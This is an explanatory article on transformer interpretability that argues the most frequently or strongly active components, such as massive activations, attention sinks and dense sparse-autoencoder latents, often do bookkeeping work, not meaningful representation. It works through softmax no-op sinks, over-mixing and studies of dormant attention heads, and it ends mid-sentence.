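# Why the most frequently active components of a neural network are often not the most meaningful

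## What does it mean for part of a network to be active, and to be meaningful?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets these weights by repeatedly correcting the network on examples. Because nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, nobody knows in advance what each part does. Interpretability researchers try to find out, usually one component at a time. A component is any part that a researcher can study as a unit, such as a single neuron. A large language model has a great many components, and the obvious place to start is with the most active ones, on the assumption that a component must matter if it is on all the time or produces very large numbers.

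That assumption often fails in transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. Many of the most active components seem to do housekeeping, while others that are equally active do real, identifiable work. Telling them apart requires more precise terms, because "active" and "meaningful" each have several meanings.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the original one plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats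 it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer adds until a later layer cancels it. The model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens and contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's residual stream, called a query, a key and a value. The rescaled dot product of one token's query and another token's key gives a score for how well they match. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual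 stream of the token that supplied the query. In the language models discussed here, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Because the weights always sum to one, a head must attend to at least one token even when none holds useful information.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a list of numbers typically three or four times as long, applies a nonlinear function, and then compresses the result back to the original size. People usually call the entries of the longer list the transformer's neurons.

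Before either block reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales it. The usual choice is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of an older method; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families with it. RMSNorm divides each entry of the vector by the root mean square of all *d* entries and multiplies it by a learned gain *g*:

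$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

With all gains at 1, the vector (3, 4, 0, 0) is divided by its root mean square, 2.5, and becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Doubling every entry leaves the output unchanged, because the divisor doubles too. The vector (1000, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002), so the largest entry shrinks to a modest size and the others nearly vanish. A number's size in the residual stream is therefore a poor guide to its size when it reaches the next block.

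### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations to get units that are easier to read. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list *f* of mostly zeros, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

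$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function that keeps the entries of *f* from going negative. Each entry of *f* is a latent. It has an activation, which is its value on a given token, and a direction, which the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that value. The training loss, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) writes it out, has two terms:

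$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|f\|_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the sizes of all the activations, so activating a latent lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K largest activations, and a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes every activation below a learned threshold.

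Researchers hope that each latent in a sparse autoencoder will fire rarely and stand for something a person would recognise, but trained autoencoders regularly contain latents that don't. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent "dense" if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and note that a substantial fraction of latents fire on between 10% and 50% of tokens.

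### Active how?

"Active" can refer to how often a component fires, measured as the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero or some other stated threshold. It can also refer to magnitude, or how large the activation is when the component fires. People also loosely call a token active when it receives a lot of attention, but this describes a position in the text rather than a component. All three produce bright spots on a plot, so they are easy to confuse.

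Massive activations show how far apart they can be. These are a handful of values in the residual stream that are about a thousand or more times the median. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found at most four of them in any sequence they gave to Llama 2 7B, all on two tokens: the first one, and the first full stop or line break. In the larger Llama 2 13B they occur on the first token only. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens that comes to less than 0.05% of positions. Yet hardly any sequence lacks them. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried the vocabulary of seven models item by item in first position, over 98% of items in every model set off massive activations. So these values are enormous and turn up in practically every text, but their firing frequency, counted by token, is close to nil. (The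 tokens that carry them also tend to be attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever they say, so they are active in that sense as well.)

The choice of what to count over matters for latents too. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) looked for latents in Llama 3.1 8B that fire at least once in every one of 100 sentences in a given language. Nearly all of them also fired in every one of 100 strings of random tokens, so firing in every sentence does not show that a latent marks the language. Discarding these typically left fewer than five latents per language. Many of the discarded latents seemed to respond to things like punctuation and whitespace, which appear in text of any language.

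### Meaningful how?

A component may be called meaningful because a person can say what it responds to, or because removing it changes the model's output. A stricter version of the removal test requires that one particular behaviour changes while the rest stay the same. This is probably closest to what people mean when they say a component "is for" something.

Researchers usually remove a component by replacing its activation with either zero (zero ablation) or its average over many inputs (mean ablation). The results can be very different for a component whose activation hardly varies, because mean ablation leaves it nearly unchanged.

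A component can have a clear label and almost no effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in one of Google's open Gemma 2 models that fires on the word "primary". They listed the 20 tokens that the latent's direction should promote most, and 82% of the tokens on which it fired hardest were on the list. But when they amplified the latent, the probability of the listed tokens hardly moved, and when they amplified it very strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying another latent produced fluent sentences about hair, even though none of the tokens on which it fired hardest were among the hair words it promotes. Across samples from every layer of two models, most latents scored near zero on at least one of the two measures, the overlap between tokens or the effect of amplification. The paper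 tested amplifying latents, which is different from removing them.

Conversely, some dense latents affect the model's output but are hard to name. Some of those that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied near the end of Gemma 2 2B are hard to describe from the tokens on which they fire. When the researchers held the residual stream at a constant value along these latents' directions, some of the ablations shifted the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. This causal effect is diffuse, in that it makes the model more or less certain in general and has no obvious subject matter.

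Lastly, a component can matter for one behaviour but have little effect on overall performance. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a 2018 study of image classifiers, removing a unit that responds to beds hardly reduced total accuracy, but accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels dropped by more than 10%. Similarly, when Wong and colleagues removed the top two language-specific latents in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, prediction error rose substantially for that language and negligibly for the others, much as *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reported earlier. On a test set with very little Portuguese, the average error would hardly show the loss of the Portuguese latents. The exception was English, where removing the latents did almost nothing, possibly because the model spreads information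 specific to English over many of them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinctions. It also reports that when the same latent was removed in many different contexts, the change in the output seldom had a consistent direction. There may therefore be no single answer to what a latent does, even if it has a clear label and a measurable effect.

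This matters because strong activation evidence does not reliably go with strong effects. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked latents by a statistical score based only on how their activations vary with the answer. Zero-ablating the top latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zero-ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it was a much smaller edit to the model's activations. They acknowledge choosing the example after the fact, but their tests on four model-autoencoder pairs support the same conclusion.

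### How much a firing can tell

There is a general argument for expecting little from a component that is always on, and it comes from information theory. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so rare events carry more. Averaged over both possible states, on and off, a component that fires on a share *p* of tokens carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used this quantity, the entropy, as one candidate measure of a neuron's importance, after reducing each neuron to an on/off state. For a few firing frequencies it gives:

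| Fires on | Bits per token, on average | Bits when it fires | Bits when it stays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of tokens | 0.08 | 0.014 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 | 0.0014 |

You learn almost nothing about an input from seeing a component fire if that component is active on 99% of inputs, but seeing one that is active on only 0.1% of inputs fire narrows the possibilities by a factor of a thousand. This is the intuition behind preferring sparse latents, and it is correct for a single firing.

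The argument is weaker when information is averaged over all tokens. The on/off state of the 99% component carries about seven times as much information per token as that of the 0.1% component, because the rare tokens on which it doesn't fire are informative. The on/off state carries the most information when a component fires on 50% of tokens, so a dense latent that fires on between 10% and 50% of tokens carries more than either. The argument shows that the firing of a nearly constant component is uninformative, but not that the component itself is.

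Looking only at whether a latent is on or off also leaves out magnitudes. Suppose a latent is on for every token but takes 16 distinguishable levels equally often. Its on/off state carries zero bits, but its value carries four. Some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B behave somewhat like this. Their directions track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text, so a person can name what they follow.

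Finally, the amount of information a neuron carries doesn't measure how much the network uses it. Amjad and colleagues point out that a neuron can vary greatly with a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the task. They also give an opposite example, in which two neurons are each independent of the right answer but together determine it, because the answer depends on whether exactly one of them is on. A network can even rely completely on a constant, which carries no information, as it does with massive activations.

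### The claim

The claim to test is that the transformer components that fire most often, take the largest values or draw the most attention are often bookkeeping. Bookkeeping components keep the computation in order, for example by supplying a constant offset or setting a scale, without representing what the input says. They don't stand for something in the text or serve one particular behaviour, but they can still be indispensable. A component would count against the claim if it were active nearly all the time, someone could state its job, and removing it damaged that job in particular. If such components were common among the most active ones, "often" would be too strong.

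## Why do attention heads give most of their attention to a token that says little?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In language models it is usually the first token, which is often just a special marker for the beginning of the text. It appears as a bright vertical stripe on a plot of attention weights.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) described this pattern before it had a name. BERT is an early Google language model whose heads can attend both forwards and backwards, and its input has a separator token after each passage. On 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long, the separators received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. They would have received about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly.

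Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply to the current word. They called this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 87% of the time, but for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. As a check, they estimated how much the model's error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. For weights on the separator, the estimate was very small from layer 5 onwards. If the separator instead collected a summary of the passage for other heads to read, attention from it should spread over the whole passage, but more than 90% of that attention went to the separators themselves.

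The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). A chatbot that runs indefinitely can't store the keys and values of every past token, so the obvious solution is to keep only the recent ones. When Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping the last 1,024 tokens, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between) rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed some tokens in those positions, but their content hardly mattered. The damage from dropping the opening tokens varied a lot between models, and in Falcon 7B perplexity rose only from about 12 to 18.

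The arithmetic of softmax explains two findings that seem to conflict. The exact weight on the sink makes almost no difference in BERT, but losing the sink severely degrades Llama 2's performance.

### How common are sinks?

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed the measure that most later work uses. For each head, take the attention that the first token receives and average it over all *T* positions in the text. The metric is the share of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold ε:

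$$\text{Sink}_1^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A^{l,h}_{i,1} > \epsilon\right)$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *H* is the number of heads per layer, and *A* with subscripts *i*,1 is the weight that position *i* gives to the first token. Gu and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and *T* to 64, and admit that no principle picks out the best threshold. Their results, as percentages of heads, were:

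| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Sinks still form when the text is gibberish, so they don't depend on the content. In three of the models, they disappear when every token is the same, because these models then compute identical vectors at every position and nothing distinguishes the first token from the others.

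The share of heads that qualify depends heavily on the threshold. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raised it to 0.8 and found that 46.0% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B still qualified, along with 73.5% in the 70B model and 78.3% in the 405B model. These figures count heads, although the paper's introduction describes the last one as almost 80% of the attention, and *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) repeats that wording. If 78.3% of heads each give the first token more than 80% of their attention, the average over all heads must be at least about 63%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a direct measurement by Qiu and colleagues, who found that the first token in a model with 15 billion parameters received 46.7% of the attention averaged over layers,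 and 83% in one layer.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, also lists sinks in image models, where they tend to fall on patches of plain background. Recent large models still have sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a design in which each position attends only to a selected part of the text. Many heads in this design put noticeable attention on the start of the sequence even when nothing forces the selection to include it.

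### How softmax makes a no-op

Softmax weights always sum to one, so lowering all of a head's scores by the same amount can't turn the head off. The common factor cancels, and the weights stay the same. A head that scores every token equally outputs the average of their value vectors rather than zero, and the model adds the result to the residual stream whether or not it is useful there.

A head can still produce an output close to zero by putting nearly all its attention on a token with a very short value vector.

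Suppose the sink has a score of 10 and 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0. The sink's weight is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+1000\,e^{0}} \approx \frac{22{,}026}{23{,}026} \approx 0.957$$

and the other tokens share the remaining 0.043. If the sink's value vector has length 0.05 and all the others have length 1, the length of the output is at most

$$0.957\times 0.05 + 0.043\times 1 \approx 0.09$$

It reaches this maximum only if all the value vectors point the same way. Without the sink, the maximum would be 1.

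The head can still respond when a token is relevant. If one of the 1,000 tokens scores 15, it gets 99.3% of the weight and the output has a length close to 1. The sink's score works as a threshold that a token's score must exceed before the head produces much output.

The example also shows why deleting the sink can be harmful. Without it, the other 1,000 tokens share all of the attention, so each one's weight rises by a factor of 23. The head then adds a full-sized average of irrelevant tokens to the residual stream. Xiao and colleagues explain the collapse of Llama 2 this way, since its first tokens had supplied much of the softmax denominator. Clark and colleagues' check estimated the effect of changing one weight while the others stayed the same, so it captured only what the separator itself adds, which can be almost nothing even when the separator holds down the weights of all the other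 tokens.

Trained models have the short value vectors that this explanation depends on. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues studied a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and found that the first token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

Better evidence comes from models of about 60 million parameters that Gu and colleagues trained themselves. They gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token, and fixed its value vector at zero so that attention to it added nothing. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token, while the models predicted text as well as before. When they instead fixed the value vector at a length of 20, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26% had a sink on the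 first token again. So the sink forms where attention has little effect. It also depends on the rule that attention weights must sum to one. In models without that rule, fewer than 1% of heads had a sink.

### Attention weight is not contribution

It is tempting to read an attention plot as a map of what the model uses. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that this ignores half of the calculation. They wrote the output of a head at position *i* as

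$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where α is the attention weight and *f*(*x*) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix. They proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of the whole term, ‖α*f*(*x*)‖, instead of by α alone. In the worked example, the sink has 22 times as much weight as all the other tokens together. By the length measure, its contribution is 0.048, while theirs add up to 0.043.

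Measured this way, the separator in BERT contributed little despite its large share of the attention. Heads that gave the separator more weight also tended to give it a shorter vector, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the token that opens the input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and about zero for all other tokens. These results support the no-op reading more directly than the weights could.

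They also found that the more common a word was in BERT's training data, the shorter its vector *f*(*x*) tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), whereas attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words by shrinking their vectors rather than by attending to them less, which a plot of attention weights would not show.

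Length is an imperfect measure of a vector's effect, because two long vectors can cancel each other out and a short one can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Length also leaves out the sink's effect on the denominator. The first token of Llama 2 would therefore seem nearly irrelevant by this measure, although deleting that token and its neighbours breaks the model.

Attention weight isn't always misleading. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) studied transformers that predict properties of molecules, with atoms in place of tokens. Bismuth removed all attention to the most-attended atom and compared the resulting error with the error from removing all attention to a random atom. In models that score pairs of atoms by a dot product, as language models do with tokens, the first error was 1.00 to 1.22 times the second, so the most-attended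 atom mattered little more than a random one. In GRIT, which computes its scores differently and rarely forms sinks, the first error was about twice the second, though with a wide margin of error.

### How a small key wins the most attention

The first token's keys are also unusually short, which is odd, since a short key ought to produce low scores. Gu and colleagues resolved this by splitting the dot product into its factors:

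$$q\cdot k = \|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the query and the key. In Llama 3 8B the product of the lengths is comparatively small for the first token, but the cosine is so large that its score still comes out far ahead. For instance, a query of length 10 and a key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 give 18. A key five times as long with a cosine of 0.1 gives only 10.

For this to work in every text, the sink's key must point in a predictable direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects its vector. That vector also contains the massive activations. Normalisation shrinks everything else in the vector, so the massive activations dominate it and make the first token's key different from the others.

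The vectors of the other tokens also make it easy for a head to attend to the first one. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, showed that a single query-key matrix can make a whole group of tokens attend most to the first token if none of their vectors has a positive cosine with the first token's vector. The matrix can then convert pointing away from the first token's vector into a high attention score for that token. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, they found no token that violated this condition.

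Bismuth's experiments on molecules suggest that the dot product makes sinks much more common. Replacing only GRIT's scoring rule with a dot product raised the share of heads with a common sink from 9% to 68% on the same molecules. The change also made the model much less accurate, but between two equally accurate versions, the share was still 21% with GRIT's rule and 53% with the dot product. Sinks formed somewhat differently than in Llama, since in these models an atom can draw attention by having a long vector. When Bismuth doubled the length of one atom's vector, that atom became a sink in up to 39% of heads with the dot product and in at most 0.2% with GRIT's rule.

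### Do sinks keep tokens from blurring together?

The no-op account explains how a head can do nothing, but not why so many heads in a large model do nothing so often. Barbero and colleagues argue that doing nothing protects the model from "over-mixing". Every attention block adds a weighted average of other tokens to each token's vector, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. Suppose each layer moved every token's vector 10% of the way towards their average. After 126 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 405B, the differences between the vectors would have shrunk to less than two millionths of their original size. If each layer moved them only 1% of the way, 28% of the original differences would remain. Real transformers don't behave this simply, because the residual stream preserves each token's own vector and the feed-forward blocks can pull tokens apart again.

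Their mathematical argument concerns how far a small change to one token can spread. If token *i*'s starting vector changes slightly, the effect on token *j* after *L* layers has an upper bound:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$$

A path from *i* to *j* takes one step per layer, either moving to a later token or staying in place. Each ᾱ is the attention weight for one step, summed over heads, plus a term for the residual stream, and *C* is a constant that bounds how much any layer can amplify a change. Attention that goes to the first token is not available for steps between the others, so the products of ᾱ shrink. The first token doesn't pass on changes in later tokens, because it never attends to them. Deeper models and longer texts have more paths, so Barbero and colleagues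 predicted stronger sinks for both. This prediction is an informed guess rather than a theorem, because the bound treats the attention weights as fixed and gives only a maximum.

They first tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. With the beginning marker in place, the change had a limited effect on the vectors of other tokens. Without the marker, attention became much more even and the effect spread much further. This is what the account predicts, but removing the marker may simply break the model, as one of their later experiments suggests.

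To test the effect of context length, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces formed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer pieces formed many more. All the models reached similar prediction error, so the difference wasn't due to some having learned better. Gu and colleagues had similarly found that when they limited how far back each token could attend, sinks appeared only if the window was large enough.

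The evidence on depth is weaker. It comes from the three Llama 3.1 models, which have 32, 80 and 126 layers but also differ in width and number of heads, so the rise from 46% to 78% of heads can't be attributed to depth alone. Gu and colleagues compared five families of models at the lower threshold and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. In Llama 2, the figure was 92.5% for the 7B model and 91.7% for the 13B.

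The last set of experiments varied data packing, which joins training documents together and cuts them into equal pieces, so a piece can begin mid-sentence. Models trained this way, with no fixed marker at the start, still had a sink on the first token in 65% of heads. The figure was 91% for models trained with a marker always in first position. But removing the marker from these models at test time eliminated the sinks and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56 (a rise in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900). A model can evidently form a sink on whatever token comes first, but it learns to depend on a particular token if that token is always there. This dependence may partly explain the effect of removing Gemma's marker.

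Barbero and colleagues expected that the only important property of a sink is that it comes first in the sequence. That seems too strict, since Gu and colleagues moved the sink to the second or third position by always placing the same token there during training.

The two accounts fit together fairly well, because the no-op lets heads stay idle, and idle heads limit over-mixing. The over-mixing account also depends on the no-op. If the sink had a long value vector, every token attending to it would receive the same large addition, which would make the tokens more alike. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes a compatible pattern in models of up to 120 billion parameters, where tokens mix broadly in the early layers and much less in the middle layers, where the sinks are strong.

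Súkeník and colleagues checked whether more even attention makes tokens more alike, since a head's value and output matrices could undo the mixing. In the trained models they measured, the matrices seldom did this, and replacing the models' attention with uniform attention made the tokens markedly more similar.

They also noticed that avoiding over-mixing doesn't by itself require a sink, since a token that attends only to itself doesn't mix with others either. Some heads do work this way. In 9.5% of Gemma 7B's heads, at least 40% of the attention goes from tokens to themselves, though in Llama 3.1 8B the figure is only 0.6%. Heads may favour sinks partly because training usually penalises large weights. In a simplified setting with *T* tokens after the first, the penalty for the query-key matrix grows with √(*T*+1) for a sink but with *T*+1 for self-attention, so with 1,000 such tokens the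 sink's penalty is about 32 times smaller. Self-attention also adds something to the residual stream, which later layers may have to correct.

However, sinks can form even when there is little over-mixing to prevent. Bismuth's molecule models have only ten layers, and their atoms showed little tendency to become alike, yet the dot-product versions formed sinks readily. Protection from over-mixing could still explain why sinks get stronger as language models train on longer texts, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for sinks to form.

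## When is an attention head that attends to a sink doing nothing?

A head can stay idle by attending to a sink with a short value vector, but a bright stripe on its attention plot doesn't prove that it is idle. Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and a head that shows the stripe on one kind of text can do essential work on another. To tell whether a head is idle, researchers have to look at its value vectors and outputs, and then change them to see what happens.

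### Active and dormant heads

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small task that needs an attention head on some tokens and not on others. In each string of characters, the next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a "t", an "e" or a space, however, the next character is a copy of the one just before that trigger.

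In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward block learned to predict ordinary characters, and the head learned to copy the character before each trigger. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character. Everywhere else, it attended to the marker at the start of the text, which had the shortest value vector. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, predictions after triggers became worse than random guesses, while the other predictions were as good as before. They call the head active on triggers and dormant on other characters.

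Guo and colleagues found the same behaviour in Llama 2 7B. Head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero) attends mostly to a sink on Wikipedia text but not on code from GitHub. Zeroing its output raised the prediction error substantially on code but hardly at all on Wikipedia, so a test on Wikipedia alone would have made the head look useless. They chose this head because the conditions that activate it are easy to describe. They report that many other heads also switch on and off with context, though their conditions may be harder to describe.

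They also explain why heavy attention and short value vectors tend to develop together. In a simplified version of the task, they proved that each reinforces the other. While the sink's value vector is small, training keeps raising the sink's attention score, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time. While the score is high, training shrinks the value vector. This happens when the model already predicts well without the head, so that adding ordinary value vectors would make the prediction worse. Saved versions of OLMo 7B, an open language model, show a similar pattern. Between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, the gap between the sinks' scores and those of other tokens grew as the sinks' value vectors shrank.

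### How many heads are idle on a given input?

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for idle heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. They took six measurements of each head:

| Measurement | Sign of an idle head |
|---|---|
| Attention to the first token, averaged over positions | High |
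| Entropy of the attention weights, averaged over positions | Low (attention falls on few tokens) |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Short |
| Length of the value vectors, averaged over tokens | Short |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Short |
| Length of the head's output, averaged over tokens | Short |

Each measurement gave two scores, one raw and one divided by the average for all heads in the same layer, for a total of 12. For every input, the researchers scored all the heads and zeroed the output of each one whose score passed a threshold. The set of zeroed heads therefore changed from input to input, unlike in pruning, which removes parts permanently. The researchers varied the threshold to find the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

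When researchers scored heads by their attention to the first token, they could zero 4.61% of heads on average. With the best of the other 11 scores for each model, they could zero 12.18%, so a researcher relying on first-token attention would miss more than 7% of all heads. The difference was largest in the OLMo 2 models. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, they could zero 1.46% of heads using first-token attention and 19.54% using the best other score. In three of the 14 models, first-token attention did slightly better than all the other scores.

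The 12.18% is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, picked on the same test. But one score did well on almost every model. The average length of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, ranked first in eight models and in the top three in 13.

First-token attention does badly partly because the first token isn't always the sink. Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo 2 7B uses two sinks. To make this score flag 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct on MMLU, the researchers had to lower its threshold to 0.077, so it flagged heads that gave the first token less than a tenth of their attention. The entropy score doesn't have this problem, because it detects attention concentrated on any few tokens. Yet it was never the best score on MMLU, which suggests that attention weights are a poor indicator of which heads are doing nothing,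 even when the sink can be anywhere.

Output length works better than attention to the sink because it also takes the value vectors into account. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a sink with a value vector of zero, and 20% to a token with a value vector of length 5. Its output has length 1, which may be ordinary for that layer, even though the plot shows a strong sink. A head with no sink can also produce almost no output if it spreads its attention over many tokens with short value vectors.

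The two approaches pick out quite different heads. The researchers set every score to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Apart from the rescaled version of first-token attention, no score shared more than 19% of its flagged heads with first-token attention. Chance alone would give about 10%.

### What a multiple-choice test can miss

MMLU is a fairly insensitive test for idle heads. The model reads five solved examples and a question, and the evaluator checks which answer letter gets the highest probability. Removing a head can change all four probabilities and still leave the same letter most probable. A 1% drop in accuracy also corresponds to about 140 questions, which could all come from one or two subjects. If some answers improve while others get worse, the changes partly cancel and the net drop is smaller.

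The share of removable heads depends on the test. It averaged 21% on PIQA, which has questions about everyday physical tasks, and 14% on WinoGrande, which has questions about what a pronoun refers to. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore describe the MMLU figure as conservative. PIQA, which offers only two answers per question, may instead be less sensitive to damage.

None of these tests requires the model to write anything. When a model writes, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the researchers note that wrongly zeroing one head could spoil everything that follows. Their method also treats a head as idle or active for a whole input, whereas the head in Guo and colleagues' task switched between the two from one character to the next. MMLU inputs with five examples run to about 3,000 tokens. A head that does something important on only ten of those tokens would have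 a small average output, so the method might zero it. The 12% is best understood as the share of heads these models can do without when picking an answer letter.

In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) used a different test, removing heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, sound and text. On questions that check whether the sound misleads the model about what is in the video, removing a head with a sink score of 0.78 lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing one with a score of 0.76 raised it by 0.9 points. These examples come from opposite ends of a ranking, so chance may explain part of the difference.

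Yoo and colleagues take the result as a sign that the sinks' value vectors carry useful information. The result could also come from the attention these heads give to other tokens. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model may depend on its first token even if it can do without some of the heads that attend to that token.

### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

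Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how short the sink's value vector has to be for a head to do nothing. Suppose that some group of tokens all give the sink at least 1 − ε of their attention, that no value vector is longer than *V*, and that the head's output for these tokens is never longer than δ. The length of the sink's value vector then has an upper limit:

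$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

Here the value vectors include the effect of the head's output matrix. The proof splits the output into the sink's contribution, which is its value vector times at least 1 − ε, and the combined contribution of all the other tokens, which is a vector no longer than ε*V*. The other tokens can cancel only a little of what the sink adds, so with *V* = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the sink's value vector can be at most about 0.16 long. If the sink gets all the attention, ε is zero and the output is the sink's value vector, so the head does exactly nothing only if that vector is zero.

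If the vector isn't short, the head adds nearly the same thing to every token that attends to the sink. Fesser and colleagues call this "broadcast". It leaves a recognisable trace in the matrix *U* whose rows are the head's outputs for each token. The rows are all close to multiples of one vector, which means that the matrix is close to having rank one. The researchers measured this with the stable rank:

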